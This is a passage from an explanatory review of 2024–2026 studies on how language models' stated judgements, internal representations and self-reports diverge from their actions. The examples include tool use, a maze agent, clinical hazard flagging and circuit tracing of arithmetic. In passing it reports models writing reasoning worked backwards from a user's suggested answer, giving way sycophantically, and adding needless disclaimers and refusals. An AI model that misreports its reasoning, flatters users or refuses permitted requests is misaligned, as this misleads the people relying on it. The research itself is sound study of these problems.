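GPT-4o disagreed with itself 32 per cent of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 only 2 per cent. GPT-4o's judgements may therefore be too unstable to count as a single model in use, like those of the game players who changed their forecasts within seconds. DeepSeek-R1 was consistent but still misclassified 23.5 per cent of other people's examples. It may have been applying its own slightly wrong idea of some concepts, in which case its errors could show what that idea was, as a pupil's wrong answers can show how she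 subtracts. But it may also have agreed with itself because the examples it wrote were obvious.

In a further test, nine language models answered questions from a widely used multiple-choice exam, made up new questions on the same topics, answered those and then marked the answers. Claude correctly worked out that two people whose great-grandfathers were brothers are third cousins, then marked this answer wrong. The language models also marked answers to which they had deliberately added a mistake. Their marks differed from the expected ones 31 per cent of the time. The researchers treat this as a minimum for how often misunderstandings occur, because either the answer or the mark must be mistaken. That is too strong, because the researchers told the language models to pass an answer only if all of its reasoning was completely correct, so they could reject an answer over a detail unrelated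 to the concept.

These tests also differ from the one with Gemma 2, which had its scores in its context when it chose. A language model that defines a slant rhyme in one session has no access to that definition in the next unless somebody supplies it. Repeating the classification task with the model's own definition in the prompt would show how many errors come from failing to recall the rule.

### Choosing tools in 2026

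Newer language models can use tools, such as a search engine or a weather service, and have to decide when they need one. Li, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *From Knowing to Acting*, tested both the decision and the explicit judgement behind it. They wrote 1,076 tasks of three kinds. Some need tools, for example because the answer depends on live data. Others, such as translating a sentence, need none. Mixed tasks need tools for only one part, such as a question that asks for the capital of France and today's weather there.

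For each task, the researchers first asked the language model which tools it would need, without letting it use any. Separately, they gave it the task and the tools and watched what it did. The gap is the share of tasks where the model judged correctly but acted wrongly, minus the share where it judged wrongly but acted correctly. A positive gap means the model judges better than it acts. The table shows some of the results in per cent, with the gap in percentage points.

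| Language model and task | Both right | Only judgement right | Only action right | Both wrong | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, ordinary version, tools needed | 53 | 44 | 1 | 2 | 42.58 |
| Qwen3, reasoning version, tools needed | 92 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 1.96 |
| DeepSeek-R1, tools needed | 51 | 45 | 1 | 3 | 44.51 |
| Qwen3, ordinary version, no tools needed | 6 | 2 | 39 | 53 | −37.18 |
| Qwen3, reasoning version, no tools needed | 5 | 20 | 14 | 62 | 6.28 |
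| GPT-4o, no tools needed | 15 | 10 | 32 | 44 | −22.11 |
| GPT-4o, mixed | 1 | 5 | 5 | 89 | 0.00 |
| GPT-5.5, mixed | 14 | 57 | 1 | 28 | 55.98 |

In the first two rows, the gap nearly closes for Qwen3's reasoning version, which writes out its thinking before it answers. This version recognised that it needed tools and then used them, and it completed 98 per cent of these tasks, against 64 per cent for the ordinary version. Li and colleagues conclude that reasoning turns correct judgements into correct actions. DeepSeek-R1 is a counterexample, because it also reasons before answering but had an even larger gap than the ordinary Qwen3.

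The results for tasks that need no tools suggest that the reasoning version of Qwen3 may have been more inclined to use tools in general. It correctly left the tools alone in only 18 per cent of these tasks, compared with 45 per cent for the ordinary version. A language model that said it needed every suitable tool, and always used it, would show no gap between what it says and what it does on tasks that require tools. Those tasks alone are not a diagnostic situation, because good judgement and a habit of using tools lead to the same actions.

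GPT-4o often made the opposite mistake on tasks that need no tools. In 32 per cent of them, it said it needed a tool, then managed without one. An examiner who relied on its self-report would have underrated it. Its gap of zero on mixed tasks does not show good self-knowledge, because it was usually wrong both in what it said and in what it did.

The scoring seems harsh for some of these actions. The figures suggest that an action counted as right only if it used exactly the required tools, so one unnecessary search would make it wrong. Qwen3-Max, a larger version, acted wrongly by this standard in about 82 per cent of the tasks that needed no tools but still completed 96 per cent of them. An unnecessary search takes time and money, but a language model may also run one as a precaution, to check an answer it could give without searching. Other language models also did most of the labelling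 of tools as necessary or unnecessary, although people who rechecked 400 of the tools agreed with about 90 per cent of the labels.

Even so, on mixed tasks GPT-5.5 named the right tools 71 per cent of the time but used exactly those tools 15 per cent of the time. Older and smaller language models are therefore not the only ones that judge better than they act.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) found a much smaller mismatch in *A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models*, a study of cancer treatment. They gave nine language models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, 2,005 treatment decisions. In 3 to 9 per cent of the decisions, a model mentioned the correct next step in its reasoning but gave a different final answer.

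Zhang and colleagues call these failures of decision rather than gaps in knowledge. This may be too generous in some cases, because a doctor who lists four possible treatments and rejects the right one did not know it was right. More often, the right answer seems to have been missing from the models' reasoning. None of the nine language models answered correctly on 36 per cent of the 1,586 questions based on treatment guidelines. Getting the models always to act on their own reasoning would therefore remove only a small part of their errors.

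The newest language models in the cancer study came out in April 2026, and the tool study dates from June, so neither study can show whether later models have the same problem.

### Acting on the better of the two

Without retraining Gemma 2, a programmer could have ordinary software read its list of scores and press the button with the highest one. If Gemma 2 calculated as it did in the test, this would be the right button about 87 per cent of the time. The combined system would follow the UCB rule much better than Gemma 2 does alone, although Gemma 2 itself would be no more competent.

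The same idea might help GPT-5.5 with mixed tasks, if it first named the tools it needed and the software then offered it only those. This would probably make GPT-4o worse on tasks that need no tools, because it judged correctly in 24 per cent of those cases but acted correctly in 46 per cent. A developer therefore has to test both the judgement and the action on the kind of task the system will face. These tests compare only what language models write and do, and some of the information the models fail to use may be visible only in their internal activity.

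The language models in the Potemkin study gave correct definitions nearly every time, so a publisher could use them to write a glossary of literary terms. But before using a language model to check the rhymes in submitted sonnets, the publisher should test it on some sonnets, including a few that don't rhyme.

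## A language-model agent in a maze: information it has and does not use

A language model's words and actions don't always show whether it lacked a piece of information or had it and failed to use it. Researchers with a copy of the network can also examine its internal activity. *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines gpt-oss-20b, a fairly small OpenAI language model that anyone can download, as it navigates a maze.

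The maze is a nine-by-nine grid of text characters with 39 open squares. The language model has to fetch a key, open a locked door and reach a goal. Before each move, it sees the whole grid, its own position and whether it has the key, but no record of its earlier moves. It writes out its reasoning and then moves one square up, down, left or right. A move into a wall leaves it where it was. The researchers recorded 200 runs containing 3,194 decisions. For comparison, they also had the model choose a move without reasoning first.

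### Beliefs, reports and values

Okcu and colleagues first trained probes to read from the network's internal activity which square the agent was on, whether it had the key and whether the door was open. They took one reading just before the reasoning began and another just after it ended. The probes give probabilities, such as 70 per cent for one square and 30 per cent for the next, which the researchers treated as the agent's beliefs. The table shows how often the most probable answer was correct in situations that were not in the probes' training data.

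| Information | Before reasoning | After reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Whether it has the key | 100% | 89.5% |
| Whether the door is open | 100% | 88.6% |
| Its exact square | 34.8% | 13.1% |
| Its square, to within one step | 95.5% | 60.8% |

Guessing the square at random would succeed 2.6 per cent of the time, so a little information about location remains after the reasoning.

For the second measurement, the researchers wrote 38 questions, such as whether the square immediately above the agent was a wall, and asked the language model these questions separately from its moves. In 33 situations taken from its failures, it answered 94 per cent of the questions about walls correctly. Okcu and colleagues left these answers out of the calculation that follows, because being asked a question may prompt the model to work out something it had not considered when it moved.

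For the third measurement, the researchers inferred how much the agent valued each situation from the moves it chose, using the noisy choice rule described earlier for Lena's button presses. In this calculation, a move's value is the value of the situation it leads to. They fitted separate sets of values to the moves the agent made without reasoning and those it made after reasoning.

### Two ways to lose value

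Suppose the probes give a probability of 0.8 that the agent is directly below a gap in a wall and 0.2 that it is directly to the left of the gap. Going through the gap is worth 1, and any other move is worth 0.

| Situation | Probability | Value of going up | Value of going right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below the gap | 0.8 | 1 | 0 |
| Left of the gap | 0.2 | 0 | 1 |
| Expected value | | 0.8 | 0.2 |

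The agent goes right, which has an expected value of 0.2. If it had known where it was, it could have been sure of getting 1, so its expected loss is 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. Going up had an expected value of 0.8, so 0.6 of this loss comes from choosing badly given its belief. The remaining 0.2 comes from its uncertainty, and it would have lost that much on average even if it had gone up.

The *belief-action gap*, R, is the first part of the loss, and the *value of perfect information*, I, is the second. Let b(s) be the probability of situation s, and V(s, a) the value of the situation that move a leads to from s. The expected value of a move is then E(a), the sum of b(s) × V(s, a) over all situations, and

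R = (highest E(a) for any move) − E(the move it made)

I = (sum over all situations of b(s) × the highest V(s, a)) − (highest E(a) for any move)

The two parts matter separately because an agent with a large I needs better information about where it is, while an agent with a large R could do better with the information it has.

### The gap before and after reasoning

Across all 3,194 decisions, the average losses were as follows.

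| | Before reasoning | After reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Belief-action gap, R | 0.467 | 0.268 |
| Value of perfect information, I | 0.214 | 0.314 |
| Total expected loss | 0.681 | 0.582 |

Okcu and colleagues conclude that reasoning made the agent's moves fit its beliefs better, even though the beliefs themselves became less precise.

But vaguer beliefs can shrink R without any improvement in the moves. Suppose the agent by the gap still goes right, but the probes give probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 instead of 0.8 and 0.2. Going up has an expected value of 0.6 and going right 0.4, so R falls from 0.6 to 0.2, while I rises from 0.2 to 0.4. The total falls from 0.8 to 0.6. The study's results show the same pattern.

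Another of the study's comparisons fits this explanation. The probes' readings were much vaguer in situations they had not been trained on, and R was smaller there both before reasoning (0.316) and after it (0.199). R also fell in the 2,465 decisions where every probe's most probable answer was correct, but the readings became vaguer there too. At least 2,300 of those decisions must come from situations used to train the probes, because the probes so rarely identified the exact square in new ones.

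A further problem is that the fitted values may misdescribe what the agent is aiming for, which would make its moves look like failures to act on its beliefs. In situations kept back for testing, the values predicted 29.2 per cent of the agent's moves before reasoning and 45.2 per cent after, while choosing at random among the four moves would get 25 per cent. Part of the fall in R may therefore come from a better fit after reasoning. The agent also had habits that the values can't represent, such as leaning towards going right before any reasoning, because they depend only on the square a move reaches.

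R doesn't measure mistakes in the maze either. An agent that always took the shortest route would still have a positive R if the fitted values ranked some other move higher. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, a partly overlapping team (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that the same language model solved a similar key-and-door maze in every run, and that 98.7 per cent of its moves were the best available.

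Okcu and colleagues could separate these explanations by scoring the moves made with and without reasoning against the same belief and the same values. They did check that R still fell when they changed the amount of noise in the choice rule, and they say their measurements don't identify the cause of any particular failure.

### Three moves into a wall

The most direct evidence that the agent failed to use what it knew is three moves into walls. When the researchers asked about the same grid, the language model correctly reported each time that the direction it had chosen was blocked. This evidence doesn't depend on probes or fitted values. But the three cases come from a set of 13 decisions the researchers put together mainly to study failures, so they don't show how often this happens. The question also names the direction and asks about a wall, which may be all the help the language model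 needs. Asking the players in Rutström and Wilcox's experiment what they expected likewise changed how some of them played.

Arghal and colleagues tested whether the agent's bad moves might instead be sensible moves based on a wrong map. They used simpler grids with no key or door and trained a probe to reconstruct the whole grid from the network's internal activity. The probe identified about 70 per cent of the squares correctly. It located the agent and the goal approximately, but it located walls poorly. On average, 57.9 per cent of the moves that were mistakes in the real grid would have been correct in the reconstructed one.

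Some of those matches must be accidental, because any error in the map will make some wrong moves look right. Overall, the agent's moves fitted the real grid slightly better than the reconstructed one (about 87 against 82 per cent), so the network must have had information that the probe missed. The result still raises a problem for R, because Okcu and colleagues allowed the agent to be wrong about its position, the key and the door, but calculated R as if it knew where all the walls were. If the agent overlooks a wall and heads for a gap that isn't there, the calculation may count this as a failure to act on its belief. This mistake is less likely for the next square than for the route beyond it, because the agent answered questions about neighbouring walls well.

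### Settling on a move early

To see when the agent made up its mind, the researchers interrupted its reasoning at up to 80 points in each of 1,276 decisions and made it choose at once. The average probability it gave to the move it eventually made rose from 0.35 in the first tenth of the reasoning to 0.92 in the last quarter. In the median decision, its preferred move stopped changing about halfway through. When the agent stated a decision in its reasoning, its preference had nearly always settled already, typically about 520 *tokens* (words or pieces of words) earlier.

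The halfway point can be identified only in hindsight, because it is defined as the moment after the agent's preferred move last changed. Before that point, the preferred move changed six times on average. Even when the agent gave its eventual move a probability above 0.9, its preference still had a 9 per cent chance of changing again. Stopping the reasoning as soon as it looked confident would therefore sometimes produce a different move.

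These changes of preference rarely came with a change in the accuracy of the agent's reports. In a smaller set of decisions, the researchers asked the agent six questions at each step, four about the neighbouring walls and one each about the key and the door. The preferred move changed 682 times, and the correctness of at least one answer changed in only 14 of those cases. The agent switched from a good move to a bad one 161 times, and all six answers stayed correct in 66 of those cases. However, the six questions don't cover the route, so the agent could have changed its beliefs about the route without changing any of its answers.

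### Readable information and used information

A network's internal activity may contain information that plays no part in what the network does next. Similarly, a café's receipts may show whether it was raining, because people buy more soup on wet days. An analyst could learn to infer the weather from them quite accurately, but the till does not use the weather to add up a bill. A probe may also combine pieces of information that the network never puts together.

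The second possibility also affects another of Okcu and colleagues' results. In a separate maze with four rooms, they fitted values to the best moves instead of the moves the agent had made. The values then predicted 96.0 per cent of test moves, up from 45.4 per cent. They take this to mean that the agent's internal activity contains a clearer ordering of good and bad moves than its behaviour shows. But the fitting procedure was given the best moves, so if the activity shows where the agent is, the procedure can learn which places are close to the goal even if the network never computed a route.

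Researchers can test whether a network uses some information by changing that information and seeing whether the network's behaviour changes. Okcu and colleagues changed both the language model's written reasoning and its internal activity. In one experiment, they showed the model the grid from one decision, followed by part of its reasoning from another decision in which it had moved differently. The model gave the move from the other decision a probability of 0.60 to 0.67, and the move it had originally made on that grid 0.13 to 0.17. In a second experiment, they added one sentence claiming that the model's second-choice move was correct. This sentence always changed the model's preference when the move it would eventually make had a probability below 0.7, and changed it 62.5 per cent of the time when the probability was at least 0.95. A neutral sentence changed the preference in fewer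 than 10 per cent of cases.

So the written reasoning influences the move, but that doesn't show that the agent ignores its beliefs. Reasoning taken from another decision may lead the agent to believe it is on a different square, and the move may then be sensible. The added sentence tells the agent what to do.

Editing the internal activity had much less effect. The researchers chose a stretch of up to 12 tokens at the end of the reasoning, where they could read quite well how decided the agent was. When they pushed the activity there in a direction associated with a particular move, the agent switched to that move in 3.6 per cent of cases, the same rate as when they pushed it in a random direction. When they replaced all the activity in that stretch with activity from another decision, the agent made the move from that other decision in 20.8 per cent of cases.

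An edit that works is good evidence that a network uses the information, but a failed edit is harder to interpret, because the network may hold the same information elsewhere or the edit may have been poorly made. When Arghal and colleagues replaced activity to make it seem that the agent or the goal had moved, the agent's choices changed only if they edited every layer at once. Okcu and colleagues accept that their own failed edits don't prove that the network doesn't use this information.

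### Missed hazards in patients' messages

A similar gap could be dangerous in medicine. In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested the language model Qwen 2.5 7B on 400 messages and notes about patients. Doctors had judged that 144 of them contained a hazard, such as a dangerous combination of drugs. The model flagged 65 of these, or 45.1 per cent. A probe on its internal activity distinguished hazardous from harmless messages with an *AUROC* of 98.2 per cent. Basu and colleagues subtract the first percentage from the second and report a gap of 53 percentage points between the model's knowledge and its actions.

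These figures are on different scales. Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026), in *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, define AUROC as the probability that a randomly chosen positive case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. It measures how well a system ranks cases, regardless of the score at which the system raises an alarm. The share of hazards flagged depends on that threshold. A system that ranks every hazardous message above every harmless one has an AUROC of 100 per cent, but if its threshold is too high, it may flag only 45 per cent of the hazards, or none. A system that flags every message catches all the hazards, even if it cannot tell them from harmless messages.

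The share of all 400 messages classified correctly is a fairer comparison. The language model flagged 65 hazards and passed 216 of the 256 harmless messages, so it was right about 281 messages, or 70 per cent. The probe was right about 96 per cent. The difference is 26 points, about half the reported gap.

Even this gap may be due in large part to how the researchers counted answers. They searched each response for phrases such as "call your doctor", so they missed advice addressed to the care coordinator, such as advice to contact the patient's healthcare provider. With a better list of phrases, the share of hazards counted as flagged rose from 45.1 to 72.9 per cent.

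The probe also had advantages over the language model. It was trained on examples labelled by the doctors, so it could learn what this study counted as a hazard, including concerns about privacy and missed prescriptions. The language model had only a general instruction to look for clinical hazards. In addition, a doctor had written half of the messages for the study, and these contained 132 of the 144 hazards, while the real messages were nearly all harmless. Labelling every message written for the study as hazardous and every real message as harmless would be right 80 per cent of the time. A probe on the network's first layer, where little processing has happened, was already right 95.5 per cent of the time. The probe may therefore rely largely on the wording of the messages rather than on any assessment of the patient computed by the network.

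Basu and colleagues also tried to correct the missed hazards by editing the language model's internal activity. The most successful edit made the model catch 19 of the 79 hazards it had missed, but also made it miss 4 of the 65 it had caught. Another method identified thousands of features associated with hazards, but strengthening the top 20 changed none of the model's decisions about hazardous messages. As in the maze, reading information from the internal activity was much easier than changing the behaviour by editing that activity.

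A clinic could still run the probe as a separate alarm and have a nurse check the messages it flags. The language model would not need to use the information. But the clinic should first test the probe on many of its own messages, since the study contained only 12 hazards from real patients.

### A mistake planted in a calculation

Goel and colleagues tested whether such an alarm can warn of wrong answers. They gave small language models arithmetic problems with two to four steps and, in some problems, made the answer to an earlier step wrong. Probes distinguished the altered problems from the originals with an AUROC above 98 per cent. The probes also recognised kinds of mistake absent from their training, with an AUROC of at least 91 per cent, so they had learned more than the features of a few particular errors.

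The language models gave almost no sign of noticing. The ordinary versions never expressed doubt in their answers. The researchers report that when they asked for confidence scores, the scores collapsed to two values with similar error rates. This is weaker evidence of "knowing but not saying" than it seems, because a confidence score doesn't indicate whether an earlier step is wrong. A person who had spotted the mistake and allowed for it could honestly report high confidence.

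The probes did not usefully predict which planted mistakes would lead to a wrong final answer. Their AUROC was between 47 and 53 per cent, where chance is 50. The language models may have been too weak for a fair test, since they solved only 13 to 31 per cent of the problems even without a planted mistake. Still, the result suggests that an alarm built on a probe could detect a fault in the information a system receives without predicting whether the system will cope with it.

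When the language model regenerated the earlier step without being told what was wrong, the probe's alarm went off much less often, but accuracy didn't improve to match. Removing whatever triggers the alarm therefore doesn't guarantee a better answer.

### Writing the belief into the prompt

In games with stated payoffs, researchers can measure a belief-action gap without inferring what the agent values. In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) had three language models, including gpt-oss-20b, play repeated two-move games against opponents who chose each move with a fixed probability. A probe estimated that probability from the language model's internal activity. In about 95 per cent of games, the best response to this estimate would have earned more than the language model's own play.

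This is better evidence than the maze result that language models use available information poorly. It doesn't depend on hidden information, though, because the prompt listed the opponent's past moves, and a simple predictor trained on that list came close to the probe's accuracy. The language models would also have earned more by acting on their own stated estimates, just as Gemma 2 would have done better by following the scores it had calculated.

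Sobotka and colleagues then put the probe's estimate in the prompt for the language model to read before choosing. The model's moves changed a great deal, but its earnings didn't consistently improve.

A developer could try the same thing in the maze by asking the agent which neighbouring squares are walls and adding its answers to the prompt before it moves. If the agent then stops walking into walls, the developer has a simple fix. If the agent reads that the square above is a wall and still goes up, it doesn't need more information about walls, and the developer could have ordinary software reject the move.

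## Language models describing themselves

The agent in the maze could usually report correctly whether a neighbouring square was a wall, and anyone could check its answer against the grid. A language model's reports about itself are harder to check. Researchers have traced how a model reaches an answer and compared that process with the model's explanation. They have also trained models to choose in a known way and then asked them how they choose, and given them questionnaires to see whether their answers predict their later behaviour.

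### Adding 36 and 59

Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small language model that Anthropic released in October 2024, correctly answers 95 when someone asks it for the sum of 36 and 59. If the person then asks how it got that, it explains that it added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1, and added 3, 5 and 1 to make 9.

Schools teach this method, and it works. But when Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced the calculation inside the network in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, they found a different one. They described the network's activity as a set of *features*, patterns that often stand for something a person could name, such as "a number ending in 9". Then they worked out which features influenced which others as the network produced its answer.

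The features formed two parallel paths. One path estimated the size of the sum. In it, a feature for adding something near 57 fed a feature for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60, which fed a feature for a sum near 92. The other path dealt only with the last digit. In it, a feature for a number ending in 9 fed a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9, which fed a feature for a sum ending in 5. Together, the two paths give the answer 95, the closest number to 92 that ends in 5.

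The explanation is therefore partly right. Like many people, the network has memorised what 6 and 9 make, or at least the last digit. But in the traced paths, the tens digit comes from the rough estimate of the whole sum, rather than from carrying the 1 in 15 as in the school method.

Lindsey and colleagues also found the feature for adding 6 and 9 active in a list of scientific references. The network was predicting the year of volume 36 of a journal whose numbering counts from 1959, so it needed the same sum. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for adding 9 and 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998. This is much better evidence that the network uses the feature than a probe could give by reading it.

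The tracing has limits. The companion paper, *Circuit Tracing*, explains that the researchers trace a "replacement model", in which parts that are easier to interpret approximate some of the original ones. The method also doesn't explain how the network decides which earlier words to draw information from. Lindsey and colleagues say that they got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even their successes capture a small fraction of what happens in the model. Claude 3.5 Haiku might therefore also do some carrying that they missed, but its explanation would still be incomplete because it leaves out the two paths they found.

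Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the network learned to add and to explain addition through separate processes. Training on text full of explanations taught it how people explain their sums, but didn't require the explanation to match its own calculation. The catchers who described a ball's flight from the side may have done something similar. People can't report how their neurons add either, and Anthropic makes the same point about neuroscientists and their own brains. But a person who had estimated the sum and then fixed the last digit could probably say so.

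The explanation still shows that Claude 3.5 Haiku knows the school method and could explain it to a child, but it would mislead someone who wanted to predict the model's mistakes. Anyone who believed the explanation would expect the model to sometimes forget a carried 1, while the traced paths suggest that mistakes are more likely when its estimate of the sum's size is off.

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. This is also a self-report if a reader takes it as an account of how the model reached its answer. Unlike an explanation given afterwards, it can affect the answer, as it did in the maze. But it may leave out what determined the answer, or the model may have worked backwards from a conclusion it already had. Lindsey and colleagues traced the calculations inside Claude 3.5 Haiku and found that the written steps matched them in one problem. In another, the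 model worked out the steps from an answer the user had suggested. Both kinds of reasoning can look equally tidy. Changing the suggestion helps to tell them apart, because the model's answer should change with it only if the model reasoned backwards.

### Macbeth's taste in flats

Researchers who study doctors have to estimate how much weight a doctor gives to each fact. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) avoided part of this problem by assigning the weights. They trained two OpenAI language models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, on the choices of 100 characters. For example, Macbeth always chose between flats, and Thor between refrigerators.

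The two options always differed on the same five attributes, such as size and ceiling height for flats. Each attribute had a random weight between −100 and 100. The researchers scored an option by multiplying its value on each attribute by the weight and adding the results, and the character took the option with the higher score. Suppose Macbeth's weight is 40 for size and −70 for ceiling height, and two flats are equal in everything else. On a scale from 0 to 1, the first flat has a value of 0.9 for size and 0.8 for ceiling height, and the second has 0.4 and 0.2.

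First flat: 40 × 0.9 − 70 × 0.8 = −20

Second flat: 40 × 0.4 − 70 × 0.2 = 2

Macbeth takes the second flat, which is smaller and has lower ceilings. Nobody could have guessed this from what people usually want.

The training data for both language models included 50 choices by each character but not the weights behind them. The models then made 50 new choices for each character, from which the researchers estimated the weights they were now using. These estimates correlated with the intended weights at 0.84 and 0.87, so the training had largely worked. In separate conversations, the researchers asked the models ten times for each character how heavily they were weighting each attribute, and averaged the answers. The table shows how well different sets of answers correlated with the weights in use.

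| Who answered | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Original version, never trained on the choices | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| Version trained on the choices | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| The same version after practice in reporting weights | 0.74 | 0.75 |

The first row controls for guessing. The original versions had the same general knowledge but did hardly better than chance, so general knowledge can't explain the second row. The trained models also couldn't have looked back at their choices, which they made in other conversations. Training on examples had taught them something about the weights that they could report as numbers, even though nobody had shown them those numbers.

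For the practice, the researchers showed the language models the intended weights of half the characters and tested them on the other half, then swapped the halves, so the improvement doesn't come from memorising the answers. Some of it may come from learning to express existing knowledge as weights, rather than from better self-knowledge. An assessor would benefit either way. The correlations probably understate the accuracy a little, because 50 choices give only a rough estimate of the weights in use.

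Plunkett and colleagues note that the best result reported for people is about 0.80. This is well above the family doctors' result and close to that of the language models after practice.

An assessor mostly wants to know about traits that a language model has without a researcher having put them there. In a further experiment, the language models therefore made choices for 100 new characters they had not been trained on, such as Jean Valjean choosing a breakfast cereal. Practice with the old characters improved their reports about the new ones from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o-mini. This result is more useful than the earlier one, but the weights were no longer random, so the models could have guessed them. Anyone who has read *Les Misérables* might have a fair idea of how much Valjean would care about price. Asking a different language model to guess the weights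 would show how much of the accuracy depends on self-knowledge, just as asking a colleague to guess a doctor's weights would.

Plunkett and colleagues don't claim that the language models introspected. Training on the choices may have taught the model that Macbeth dislikes high ceilings, and both its choices and its reports may draw on this one fact. Whether the model introspected doesn't matter to someone who only wants to know which flat it will recommend, but it could matter after later training. That training might change the choices without changing the description, so a developer would have to check the reports again.

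### Forecasting answers and forecasting success

Some other evidence suggests that language models have information about themselves that outsiders don't. In 2024, Felix Binder and colleagues trained language models to predict how they would respond to a prompt without actually responding, and each model predicted its own responses better than other models could. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues trained language models on examples of risky or cautious choices. The models then described themselves as risk-seeking or risk-averse, though nothing in the conversation indicated which they were.

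Binder and colleagues point out that a language model could predict its response by silently working it out and then describing it. A model that does this needn't know why it responds as it does, which limits what the experiment shows about introspection. An assessor could still use such predictions to forecast the model's behavior.

The most useful forecast for judging a language model's competence would be whether it will get something right. Suppose it answers 100 questions and gets 70 right. If it reports 70 per cent confidence in every answer, its confidence is right on average but doesn't help a user decide which answers to check. Now suppose it reports 95 per cent confidence in 60 answers, of which 57 are right, and about 33 per cent in the other 40, of which 13 are right. A user who checked only those 40 would find 27 of the 30 mistakes.

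Studies disagree on how close language models come to this. In 2022, Saurav Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic reported in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* that the models' confidence was fairly accurate. In 2025, Maxime Griot and colleagues found it much less reliable on medical questions. The results may differ because of the subject as well as the models. Some questions are obviously hard for everyone, so confidence that only tracks difficulty will look accurate on a test that mixes easy and hard questions. Plunkett and colleagues similarly point out that a language model can judge an answer by common sense without knowing how it produced the answer.

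A researcher could separate self-knowledge from a sense of what is hard by collecting questions that one language model gets right and another gets wrong, then asking each model to predict its own results. Both models get the same questions, so general difficulty can't explain accurate predictions. In the tool study described earlier, GPT-4o often claimed to need tools that it then did without.

Lindsey and colleagues found what may be part of the mechanism. Claude 3.5 Haiku has features that represent being unable to answer a question, and these are active by default. Features for a famous person, such as the basketball player Michael Jordan, switch them off. When the researchers interfered with these features, Claude 3.5 Haiku acted as if it knew things that it didn't, or as if it didn't know things that it did.

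Claude 3.5 Haiku seems to check whether a name is familiar rather than whether it can answer the question. In one case, it recognised a researcher's name and credited him with a paper that other people had written. An examiner should therefore ask obscure questions about well-known people, because confidence based on familiarity would be misplaced there. Lindsey and colleagues expect that more advanced language models may have better mechanisms, so the finding may not apply to those in use in 2026.

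### Questionnaires and behaviour

If a language model's answers to a questionnaire predicted its behaviour, a developer could replace many expensive tests with a page of questions. Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025), in *The Personality Illusion*, tested whether they do in 12 language models. They used one questionnaire on self-control and another on the *Big Five*, the personality traits that psychologists measure most often (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism).

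The language models then did tasks adapted from experiments on people. In one, they decided how many cards to turn over when each might bring a gain or a loss. Another tested for *sycophancy*, the habit of giving way to the user's opinion, by having a user disagree with the model's answer to a moral dilemma. The remaining tasks measured social stereotypes and how well the models' confidence matched their accuracy. About 24 per cent of the links between a trait and a task were statistically significant. Of these, 52 per cent were in the direction found in people, which is about what chance would give.

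The test was hard to pass, though. It measured whether differences in a language model's self-description between runs correlated with differences in its behaviour, and the runs differed only in things such as the standard instructions and the amount of randomness in the output. If a model always gives itself the same high score for agreeableness, there is no variation in the score to correlate with its behaviour, even if the score is right. Han and colleagues themselves found that training a model as an assistant makes its scores steadier.

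Their other experiment avoids this problem by changing the self-descriptions on purpose. Instructing language models to be an agreeable character strongly raised their self-rated agreeableness (a coefficient of 3.95) but had no detectable effect on how often they gave way sycophantically (0.03, with p = 0.67).

Human personality traits may also be the wrong ones to ask language models about. For *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) therefore wrote 300 questions about things language models are known for, such as needless disclaimers and refusals. Each of 25 models from 17 developers answered every question 30 times. The answers fell into five stable traits. Contreras then collected 2,500 responses to ordinary requests and had 151 people rate a sample of 300. Three language models also rated the responses, but none rated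 responses from its own developer's models. The table gives the correlations across the 25 models.

| Trait | Self-report and people | Self-report and AI judges | People and AI judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness (adapts to the user, gives structured answers) | 0.18 | 0.53 | 0.59 |
| Deference (stays within the request, withholds judgement) | −0.10 | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| Guardedness (refuses unclear requests) | −0.14 | −0.11 | 0.63 |
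| Boldness (original, opinionated) | 0.10 | −0.11 | 0.55 |
| Verbosity (disclaimers, preambles, extra offers) | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.53 |

The language models' self-reports hardly agreed with the human ratings, except perhaps on verbosity. Claude Opus 4.6, for instance, described itself as far less guarded than the average language model, while people rated it slightly more guarded than average. Even on verbosity, the self-reports had almost no relation to how many words the language models wrote (0.12). People and AI judges mostly agreed with each other, so there were real differences between the language models to detect.

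On responsiveness, the self-reports correlated much better with the AI judges' ratings (0.53) than with human ratings (0.18). This difference is just statistically significant (p = 0.04), but it is one of several comparisons that could have been. If all three measures reflected a single quality, the correlation between self-reports and human ratings should be at least 0.31, which is 0.53 multiplied by the correlation between the AI judges' and human ratings (0.59). With only 25 language models, chance could explain why it was lower. The human ratings are also less precise because they cover fewer responses, but correcting for this raises 0.18 only to 0.26.

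Perhaps language models share an idea of what a helpful answer looks like, which shapes both how they describe themselves and how they judge others. Contreras treats the result as suggestive, which seems right, but it is enough to show a danger in having AI judges check a questionnaire without human ratings. A developer who did that would have concluded that the questionnaire worked for responsiveness.

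Part of the general mismatch may come from what the questionnaire requires. It can rank 25 language models correctly by guardedness only if each accurately estimates how often it refuses and all mean the same by "agree" and "strongly agree". A language model may never have seen how often the others refuse, so it could predict exactly how it would handle a given request and still put itself in the wrong place on the scale. The ranking also depended on the form of the questions. When Contreras asked about the same tendencies through short scenarios instead of direct statements, the new ranking was unrelated to the first (a mean correlation of −0.07).

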